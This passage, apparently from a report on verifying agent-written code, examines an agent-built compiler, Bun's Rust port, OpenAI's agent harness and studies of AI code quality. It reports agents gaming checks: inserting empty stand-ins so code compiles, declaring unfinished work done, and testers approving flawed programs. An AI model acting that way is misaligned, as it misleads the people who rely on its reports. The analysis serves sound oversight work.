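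A program can also pass an impressive test without meeting its requirements, as the compiler did. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but this one calls GCC to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start up on ordinary PCs. Its own version of that code came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The compiler would still pass a test that only checked whether Linux starts. The code it generates also runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and a test for correct results would not reveal this.

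The agent-written compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's own. That is remarkable for two weeks of work, but anyone who used the compiler would be relying on code that still has errors. Carlini says it isn't a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.

At least one expert from outside Anthropic has reviewed the code. Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed, according to Willison. Carlini is more critical of the Rust code, calling it reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert. Lattner's review is good evidence about the design, but reading a compiler's code can't establish that it translates every program correctly.

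### What Bun's tests could and could not establish

Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to get rid of recurring memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to specify when to release memory. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if it releases the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting the rest.

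The work ran in about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote a piece of code and two others looked for errors in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released memory that another library was still using.

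Several early attempts went wrong. Agents working in the same folder used Git commands that interfered with one another's files, so Sumner banned the commands. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In each case he corrected the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

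The port added 1,009,272 lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,360 hours to read them, but the whole port took 264 hours. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the Zig original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences, but he had to rely mainly on the tests.

Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite runs 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million comparisons. At first, 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were really running. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

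This is strong evidence that the two versions behave alike in the situations the tests cover, but much weaker evidence about other situations. By July, the team had fixed all 19 regressions it knew of. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a statement that a condition must be true. In the Zig version, the program always ran the code inside the assertion, which also added a file to a list. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished release, so the release never added the file, and some web pages failed to update during development. The debug version, which programmers use to look for errors, still worked. A team should therefore test the same version that it gives to users.

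In another case, an agent used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right number, but none did. The change reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The change also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

The team has kept checking the code since the merge. Sumner reports 11 rounds of automated security review. The team also runs fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. About 100 billion fuzzing runs of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files in different formats, had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

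### Bun after the merge

The count of 19 regressions dates from early in the release. When Sumner wrote his post on 8 July, ordinary users could get the Rust version only through Bun's test channel. Willison found no regular release by 19 July, but confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version. Anthropic had been shipping it in Claude Code since 17 June, so it was already running on a very large number of computers.

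Sumner says that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". If the port had often crashed, somebody surely would have noticed. But like the flat revert rates at the company He and colleagues studied, the lack of complaints is only weak evidence against errors that are hard to see. Claude Code also uses only some of Bun's features.

Prisma, a database company, provides some evidence from outside Anthropic. Its engineers had problems with memory leaks and with connections that did not recover after a pause. According to a statement Sumner quotes, they tested the Rust version on the same problems and it handled them perfectly. The test is useful because Prisma chose the cases, but a satisfied customer quoted on the vendor's blog is not a random sample.

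Kelley (2026) is much more critical in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He recalls Sumner as a fast-moving newcomer who took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve and produced mediocre engineering results. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in how people explain Bun's bugs. His description of Sumner may help explain the state of the old code, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the port.

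It also matters who can maintain the result. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code, because the agents kept its structure. That would be valuable if the agents became unavailable, which is a realistic possibility. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model behind the port was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

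### OpenAI's structural rules and clean-up

OpenAI's team started with an empty repository in August 2025. The agents wrote the product and almost everything around it, including the tests, the documentation and many of the review comments. Lopopolo estimates that doing this by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

People may review pull requests but don't have to, and the team's output helps explain why. Its million lines of code came in 1,500 pull requests, or about 667 lines each. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, which would take almost eight hours to read at 300 lines an hour.

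The agents review their own changes, ask other agents for reviews and repeat this until all the reviewers approve. They can also start a separate copy of the program for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. This lets the team set requirements that an agent can measure, such as a startup time under 800 milliseconds. When fixing a bug, an agent can record a video of the failure and another of the corrected program. People decide what to build, turn users' comments into acceptance criteria and judge the results.

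Automatic rules control the structure of the code. Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and one layer may depend on another only in the permitted direction. In the billing program, such a rule would stop the discount code and the sales screen from depending on each other. Other rules limit the size of files and standardise names. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message explains how to fix the code.

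These rules seem well suited to the problems that SlopCodeBench measured, but they check the form of the code and not its results.

The team still had trouble with quality. Lopopolo says that agents copy existing patterns in the code, including bad ones, just as the wholesaler's agent might copy the rounding on every line. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the code but couldn't keep up. They then wrote down a set of principles and had agents regularly search for violations and propose corrections. Most corrections take less than a minute to review, and the system can merge them automatically.

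The team also replaced its single large file of agent instructions, which had become outdated and left less room for the task itself. Agents now get a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and automatic checks look for outdated or missing links.

Other teams should be most careful about copying the merge policy. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often handles an unreliable test by rerunning it later. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much code, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work, but he acknowledges that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with lower output. As with Cursor's browser, the argument depends on somebody noticing the errors, and the users here were mostly OpenAI's own employees, who can report a fault to the people responsible for it.

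Lopopolo reports no defect count, no cost and no measure of whether the clean-up improved the code. He also says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a program will hold up over years. The product was an internal beta, and I know of no outside assessment of its code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on Martin Fowler's website, discusses the approach and argues that a good harness should direct human input where it matters most rather than try to eliminate it. This is sensible advice, but it isn't evidence of whether the product works.

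### Checking a product that has no predecessor

Carlini could compare the agents' work with GCC, and Sumner had a test suite that existed before the port. OpenAI's team had no such reference. Its agents wrote the code, the tests and most of the reviews, so the most independent evidence came from people who used the product.

The prices of the compiler and the port don't include the cost of these references. Programmers had spent years writing Bun's tests, and GCC took far longer to develop. A firm that wants a new product of the same size for $165,000 would first have to pay for something to check it against. The wholesaler has a partial reference. It can check basic invoices against its old spreadsheet, but it has nothing to check a feature against if the spreadsheet never had it.

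Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, presents a harness design and describes two common failures. Agents tried to build a whole program at once and filled their context windows halfway through. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the program existed and declare the job finished.

To prevent this, the first session turns the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries. One entry is for a button that starts a new conversation, with steps for testing it. Every feature starts marked as failing. Later sessions work on the features one at a time, and each leaves notes for the next.

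Marking everything as failing is simple, and any team can do it. In an ordinary task list, an untested feature may look the same as a working one. With this method, it stays marked as failing until somebody has a reason to change the entry.

The list is only as reliable as whoever writes and updates it. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* points out that the two agents in this design are the same system with different instructions. The list can therefore contain the same misreadings as the code. An agent can also damage the list. A write-up of a talk on the design by AI Engineer says that the team chose the JSON data format because models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text, but that they can still do so. The official copy should therefore be kept where the coding agent can't change it, like the gate's tests.

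In a later post, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic acknowledges that the earlier design did not address another problem, agents' tendency to overrate their own work. In the new design, one agent plans the product, another builds it and a third tests it. Before each part of the work, the builder and the tester agree in writing on what will count as finished. After the builder finishes, the tester uses the program in a browser and can reject the work.

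The post compares this with a single agent asked to build the same program, a tool for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. With the three agents, the game was playable, although the player got stuck behind a wall. The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much. It also attempted far more features, and this is only one example, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tester.

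In early runs, the tester found real problems, then concluded they were minor and approved the program anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for decisions he disagreed with and changed its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic stopped testing after each part and tested once at the end. Anthropic argues that a separate tester is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. This is reasonable in principle, but a team can only learn what a model does reliably by checking its work. Even Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, failed about half of FeatureArc's features.

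### When the product is the next AI system

AI companies also use agents to develop new models. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company says people supervise this work. Claude models produced the ratings behind the 26% figure, so it depends partly on a model's assessment of work done by AI.

We can't tell from these statements how closely the supervisors check the code, but its volume has certainly grown. Anthropic says its merges per day rose more than tenfold, until the system that stores and combines changes to its code became its biggest development bottleneck.

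OpenAI has made similar claims with little detail about checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They note that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution.

Some of this work is easy to check. If an agent has to speed up a training program, someone can measure the new program's speed and compare its results with the old one's. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth doing or whether its conclusion follows from the data. Errors there can also affect later work, because if a researcher wrongly concludes that a method doesn't work, people might never try it again, and later experiments will start from a worse alternative.

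Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's version as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

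The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the research was poor. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the authors rejected both.

The agents began with promising ideas but gave them up after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals, then concluded that no such signal could work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

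More checking by AI did not solve the problem. The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewers also listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight.

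The agents did check some things well. When one result seemed to reverse an earlier finding, an agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents provided code to reproduce every result. A supervisor who only reran that code would have found little wrong with the papers.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or harness. Newer models may do better, and much of the work inside AI companies may be closer to engineering than to open-ended research. Still, the experiment suggests that supervisors should check the choice of experiments and the conclusions as well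 as the code. Those checks require people who know the question well. Kirgis and colleagues say they could include only two papers because each review took an expert days.

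## Finding and repairing unchecked work in an existing codebase

Suppose the wholesaler has skipped these checks for a year. The billing program now has 40 features, customers depend on it, and nobody knows which parts have been properly tested. A gate can keep out new unchecked code, but it doesn't address the code already there. The wholesaler has to estimate how much of that code is unchecked, decide what to check first, and choose what to do with each part.

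### Measuring the build-up

A team can calculate five measures from its project history, but each of them can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked share | Changes merged without an independent check, divided by all merged changes | An approval by someone who didn't read the code looks like a check |
| Inherited defects | Defects traced to an earlier stage, divided by all defects found | It leaves out errors that nobody has found |
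| Early rework | Lines changed or deleted within 30 days of merging, divided by all lines merged | Planned follow-up work looks like repair |
| Change-failure rate | Releases that needed an urgent fix or a rollback, divided by all releases | Many small releases lower the rate |
| Time per comparable feature | Hours to finish a standard kind of request, including repairs | A better model can hide a worse codebase |

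The unchecked share comes closest to what the wholesaler wants to know, but it depends on whether the team counts changes or lines. If 10 of 40 changes had no independent check, the share is 25% by changes. If those 10 changes contain 6,000 of the 8,000 new lines, the share is 75% by lines. The measure also covers only new work, so a team that gets it down to zero this month still has any unchecked code it merged earlier.

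Researchers often trace a defect to its origin with a method called SZZ, which takes the lines that a bug fix deleted and finds the commits that last changed them (*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, 2026). When someone corrects the wholesaler's discount, SZZ should point to the discount stage. If the agent reformatted the faulty line during the invoice stage, the original version of SZZ will point to that stage instead, though some later versions ignore formatting changes. SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check for negative quantities, because the fix deleted nothing. A rising share of inherited defects can also be a good sign, because a team that starts checking its old code will find more old errors.

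Early rework is hard to interpret, whether it is low or high. *Will It Survive?* (2026) warns that code may stay unmodified only because nobody has found its defects yet. Low revert rates have the same problem. High rework can have causes other than defects. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) looked at 20 cases in which the coding agent Devin had changed its own merged code. In 14 of them, Devin was continuing the original work or making the next in a series of similar changes.

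The choice of files also affects the result. In the same data, about a third of the lines from human contributors were in folders for generated code or code copied from other projects, which people tend to replace all at once. Including those folders raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the agents' share hardly changed. A team that overlooked this would conclude that its agents write much more durable code than its programmers do.

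The change-failure rate can fall while the number of failures rises. A team with 2 failures in 20 releases has a rate of 10%. If agents help it make 100 releases and 6 of them fail, the rate drops to 6%, but customers experience three times as many failures.

For the last measure, the wholesaler could pick a small, typical request, such as adding a purchase-order number to the invoice, and have the same model attempt it several times on a copy of the program from six months ago and several times on today's copy. The team then discards the resulting code. Using one model for both copies prevents improvements in newer models from masking a decline. If the attempts on today's copy take much longer, the program has become harder to extend, though possibly just because it has grown. In SlopCodeBench, a program's length predicted the cost of the next stage better than its erosion did.

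To estimate how much of the unchecked code is wrong, the wholesaler has to check a random sample of it against the requirements, because none of the five measures shows this. If 3 of 20 randomly chosen functions give wrong answers, the best estimate is that 15% of all the unchecked functions do, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. The interval is wide, but it is enough to reject the idea that practically everything works.

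### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed over the same months, so a trend that affects all projects equally cancels out.

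The adopters made an estimated 55% more commits in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, but the gain then disappeared. The decline in quality lasted longer. Averaged over the months after adoption, SonarQube's warnings were 30% higher than the researchers would have expected without Cursor, and code complexity was 42% higher. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, but its results table gives 42%.)

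Much of this increase came from having more code. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase size and the pace of work, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The researchers suggest that Cursor users may not create more warnings than others who write code equally fast. The wholesaler would still have to deal with the warnings.

The same analysis suggests that complexity slows later work. The paper reports that doubling complexity reduces the number of lines added by 64.5%, but the coefficient in its table implies about 39% if both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, as in the main analysis. Either way, a 42% rise in complexity is too small to cancel the early gain in speed. He, Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and think many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less or gave it up. Projects remained faster in months when developers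 were still editing their Cursor configuration.

The study ended in August 2025, so it provides little evidence about current models. It also has no data on who checked the code. It is good evidence that tool-detectable problems accumulate after adoption, but verification debt also includes errors like 10.08, which SonarQube would never flag.

### How long detected problems survive

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked individual problems instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories, each with one of five AI tools listed as an author in the project history. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still in the latest version of the repository.

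About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, with 484,366 problems in total. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. Another 6.0% were likely errors, and 4.7% were security risks. The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security risks as they removed.

Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there at the end:

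| Age of the problem | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If teams removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones should remain. The flat pattern suggests that a problem tends either to disappear soon or to stay for a long time, although the older commits also come from different tools and projects. A team with a backlog therefore has reason not to assume that old problems will disappear on their own.

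The 22.7% is approximate. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the detected problems were real, and the labels for whether a problem had survived were right about 85% of the time. If someone deleted or rewrote a file, its problems counted as resolved even if nobody had noticed them. The study also can't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code, because it has no human-written code for comparison. The researchers couldn't reliably identify commits made without AI.

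More than 90% of the commits introduced no problems, and the rest introduced 17.5 each on average. Some of the problems were serious. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin wrote a function that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Static analysis can find such an error in seconds, so running it over the whole codebase is a quick way to start a repair.

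### Whether agents' code needs more repair than people's

Studies that compare agents with people disagree. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that covered 218 repositories. In that study, the odds that a pull request would need a bug fix in the same file within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, suggests the opposite. The researchers took over 60 million bug fixes by people and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Each of the three agents they examined had made that commit less often than its share of all commits would predict. The previous commit didn't necessarily cause the bug, but in 357 cases that the researchers also traced line by line, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether AI or a person was responsible.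 The measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed, and agents may do more of their work in files where bugs are rare.

To find out why such studies disagree, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 854,139 lines of merged code in many ways, varying, for example, whether they counted lines or pull requests and whether they compared code only within a project. In 24 of 44 analyses, code from agents that people supervise, mainly GitHub Copilot, stayed unmodified longer than human code, and one analysis showed the opposite. For Devin, which works more independently, 40 of 44 analyses showed no clear difference. About one in four modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

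Merged agent code therefore doesn't seem to need an unusual amount of repair, at least in open-source projects. But maintainers had accepted all of this code, the agents opened the pull requests before August 2025, and none of the methods can count undiscovered errors. The results also give little reason to expect agents to repair their own code, since people made 87.7% of the modifications to it.

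### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. It compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

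The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different sets of tools. Autonomous agents can't publish a release, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Interactive agents alone allow a cleaner comparison. They raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%, so the gap remains but is somewhat smaller than in the headline figures.

The researchers attribute the gap between commits and releases to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to move resources to those later steps, including maintenance. But the gap doesn't measure unchecked work. Some of the extra commits may be waiting for review, and others may be discarded experiments or parts of larger releases. If reviewers are holding code back until it works, a low number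 of releases is a good sign. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The number of new apps has risen in the large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not.

### Surveys and the causes of outages

Companies that sell code-checking tools also publish figures on AI-written code, and these are weaker evidence. GitClear, which sells code analytics, measured how often developers revised code across millions of changed lines, and suggested that AI assistance was increasing the rate. But an overall rate doesn't identify which lines were responsible, and the study by Rahman and colleagues illustrates how much such results depend on the method. Sonar's survey records developers' accounts of their own checking habits and doesn't measure how often the code failed.

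Asking firms whether AI-written code was involved in any outage during the past year doesn't show whether that code is riskier than human-written code. If AI writes 42% of the code and its code is equally likely to cause an outage, a firm with three outages, each caused by one piece of code, has an 80% chance of answering yes (1 − 0.58³). A vendor could then truthfully report that AI-written code was involved in outages at four out of five such firms. A useful survey would have to compare failures per change for AI-written and human-written code, and explain how the firms told them apart.

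Companies have attributed several widely discussed outages to causes other than AI-written code. Cloudflare traced its November 2025 outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file its network relied on. Amazon Web Services traced its October 2025 outage to a timing fault in the system that manages its internet addresses. Amazon also denies that AI-written code caused its retail outages of March 2026. To attribute an outage to unchecked AI-written code, an investigator has to identify the faulty change, establish who or what wrote it, and find out which checks it passed. A team will learn more from recording these three facts about its own failures than from reading surveys.

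### Mapping what depends on what

A repair starts with a list of the program's components and which others each one uses. Tools can extract most of this from the code by following function calls. An agent can do it too, but someone should check a few of its entries against the code.

Some dependencies don't appear as function calls. The tax function may contain a copy of the discount function's rounding rule, two features may read the same database table, or an accountant may paste the monthly figures into a spreadsheet. To find these, the team can search for similar code, list everything that reads or writes each table, and ask the people who use the program's output. It should also include indirect dependents. If the invoice function uses the tax function, and the tax function uses the discount function, then invoices depend on the discount function too.

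The wholesaler can then rank the components by how likely each one is to be wrong, how many others it affects and how much harm an error would do:

priority = chance of error × (dependents + 1) × harm

The 1 stands for the component itself. Without it, a component with no dependents would score zero, even if it emailed invoices to the wrong customers. In the table, harm runs from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (lost money or a breach of privacy), and all the figures are invented.

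| Component | Lines | Chance of error | Dependents | Harm | Priority | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding function | 12 | 10% | 9 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Customer import | 250 | 30% | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Invoice sender | 400 | 20% | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Sales dashboard | 3,000 | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 20 |

The rounding function has nearly seven times the priority of the dashboard because it affects ten components, including itself, while nothing else uses the dashboard and a wrong chart does little damage. The dashboard is 250 times as long and six times as likely to contain an error. It would probably also have the most warnings from static analysis, so a team that went by the number of warnings would check it first.

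The chances of error are guesses at first. The random sample gives a starting value, which the team can raise for code that is long, has failed before or depends on something faulty. The estimates don't need to be very precise to identify the top of the ranking. For example, the rounding function would stay first unless its chance of error were below 6%.

The time each check takes can change the order further down the list. Per hour of work, the invoice sender scores 0.5 and the customer import 0.4, so it makes sense to check the sender first. The formula can also understate rare disasters. If an error in one component could expose every customer's data, the wholesaler should check that component immediately, whatever its score.

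The team should update the ranking after each check. If the customer import is wrong, the three components that use it become more suspect. If the rounding function is right, the nine components that depend on it become slightly less suspect, although they may still use it incorrectly.

### Recording what the code does now

Before anyone edits an unchecked component, the team needs a way to notice when its behaviour changes. Characterisation tests do this by running the existing code on chosen inputs and saving the results as the expected answers. Nobody has to know the right answers to write these tests, so an agent can produce hundreds in an afternoon. The inputs should include real orders as well as unusual ones, such as an empty order. Running everything twice exposes results that change by themselves, such as those containing today's date.

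The tests can preserve errors as well as correct behaviour. If someone corrects the rounding, an agent told to keep every test passing may undo the correction to restore the saved answer of 10.08. Another agent may read the test to learn how discounts work and write new code that rounds every line. Both agents would be treating the error as a requirement, although nobody decided it should be one.

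To prevent this, someone has to compare every saved answer with what the program should do. For the discount function, the result might look like this:

| Input | What the code does | What it should do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at 0.99, 15% off | 0.84 | 0.84 | Confirmed |
| Twelve lines at 0.99, 15% off | 10.08 | 10.10 | Wrong |
| Minus one item at 0.99, 15% off | −0.84 | Report an error | Wrong |
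| One item at 0.99, 110% off | −0.10 | Not specified | Undecided |

The tester can add the confirmed case to the ordinary tests. For each wrong case, the tester writes a new test with the right answer, which should fail until someone repairs the code. The wholesaler has to decide what a 110% discount means before anyone can test it. Until then, the saved answer belongs in a separate folder with a label such as "recorded, not approved". If a test in that folder fails, someone should find out why the behaviour changed, and the agent shouldn't automatically restore the old result.

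Often there is no specification to compare the code with. The wholesaler may have to work out the requirements from customer contracts, tax rules, old invoices and what the sales staff remember. An agent can draft the requirements, but it will tend to describe what the program already does, so a person who knows the business should approve each one.

Characterisation tests can also distort measures of progress. Suppose an agent writes 500 of them, and the share of code that runs during testing rises from 20% to 90%. The program is now safer to edit, but the verification debt is unchanged because nobody has compared any of the program's output with a requirement.

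Even a clear error may need care before anyone corrects it. If the accountant has been adding the missing cents by hand every month, fixing the program will make the books wrong in the other direction. The list of people who use the output shows whom to warn.

### Verify, rewrite or isolate

For each component near the top of the ranking, the team has three main choices.

To **verify** a component, the team keeps the code, tests it against the requirements and repairs what fails. This is usually the best choice when the requirements are clear and most of the saved answers are right. The rounding function is a good candidate because it has only 12 lines and takes an hour to check. Once their own code passes its tests, agents seem to extend it about as well as they extend developers' code, so there is little reason to replace working code just because an agent wrote it.

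A **rewrite** makes more sense when the agent misunderstood the task from the start. Suppose the customer import treats every delivery address as a separate customer, and 30 of its 50 saved answers are wrong. Correcting them one by one could take longer than writing 250 new lines. Agents also did much worse in SWE-Residual when they started from a failed attempt. The new version needs its own specification and independent tests, or it will be unchecked work too. The old answers are still useful because the team can run both versions on the same files and check that it can explain every difference.

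If the team can't do either yet, it can **isolate** the component, which means limiting the damage an error can do. The invoice sender could put its messages in a queue, where an employee compares the address and amount with the order before releasing them. The dashboard could have read-only access to the database, so that it can show a wrong figure but not save one. For a component that others depend on, the team can route every call through a small piece of checked code that rejects impossible values. That code would stop a negative invoice but not a wrong amount that is possible, such as 10.08, so the component still has to be checked later. Like an exception at a gate, it needs a responsible person and a deadline, and no new feature should depend on it until it has passed.

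The team can also check whether anyone uses the component. If nobody has opened the sales dashboard in three months, deleting it removes 3,000 unchecked lines and saves 20 hours of work.

Repairs should usually start with the code that other code depends on. If the wholesaler checks the monthly report first and finds it 200 short, the cause could be in the report, the invoices, the tax or the discount. If it has already checked the last three, it only has to check the report and how the report uses them. A few tests of the whole program are still useful at the start, because they can reveal serious failures before anyone has checked each part.

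The backlog shrinks only if the team checks old code faster than it adds new unchecked code. With 40 unchecked components, a team that checks five a week and adds three will need 20 weeks. If it adds six, it will never finish. OpenAI's engineers similarly couldn't keep up by cleaning up code every Friday. The wholesaler should therefore require checks on new code before it starts on the backlog. If the same team added no unchecked components, it would finish in eight weeks.
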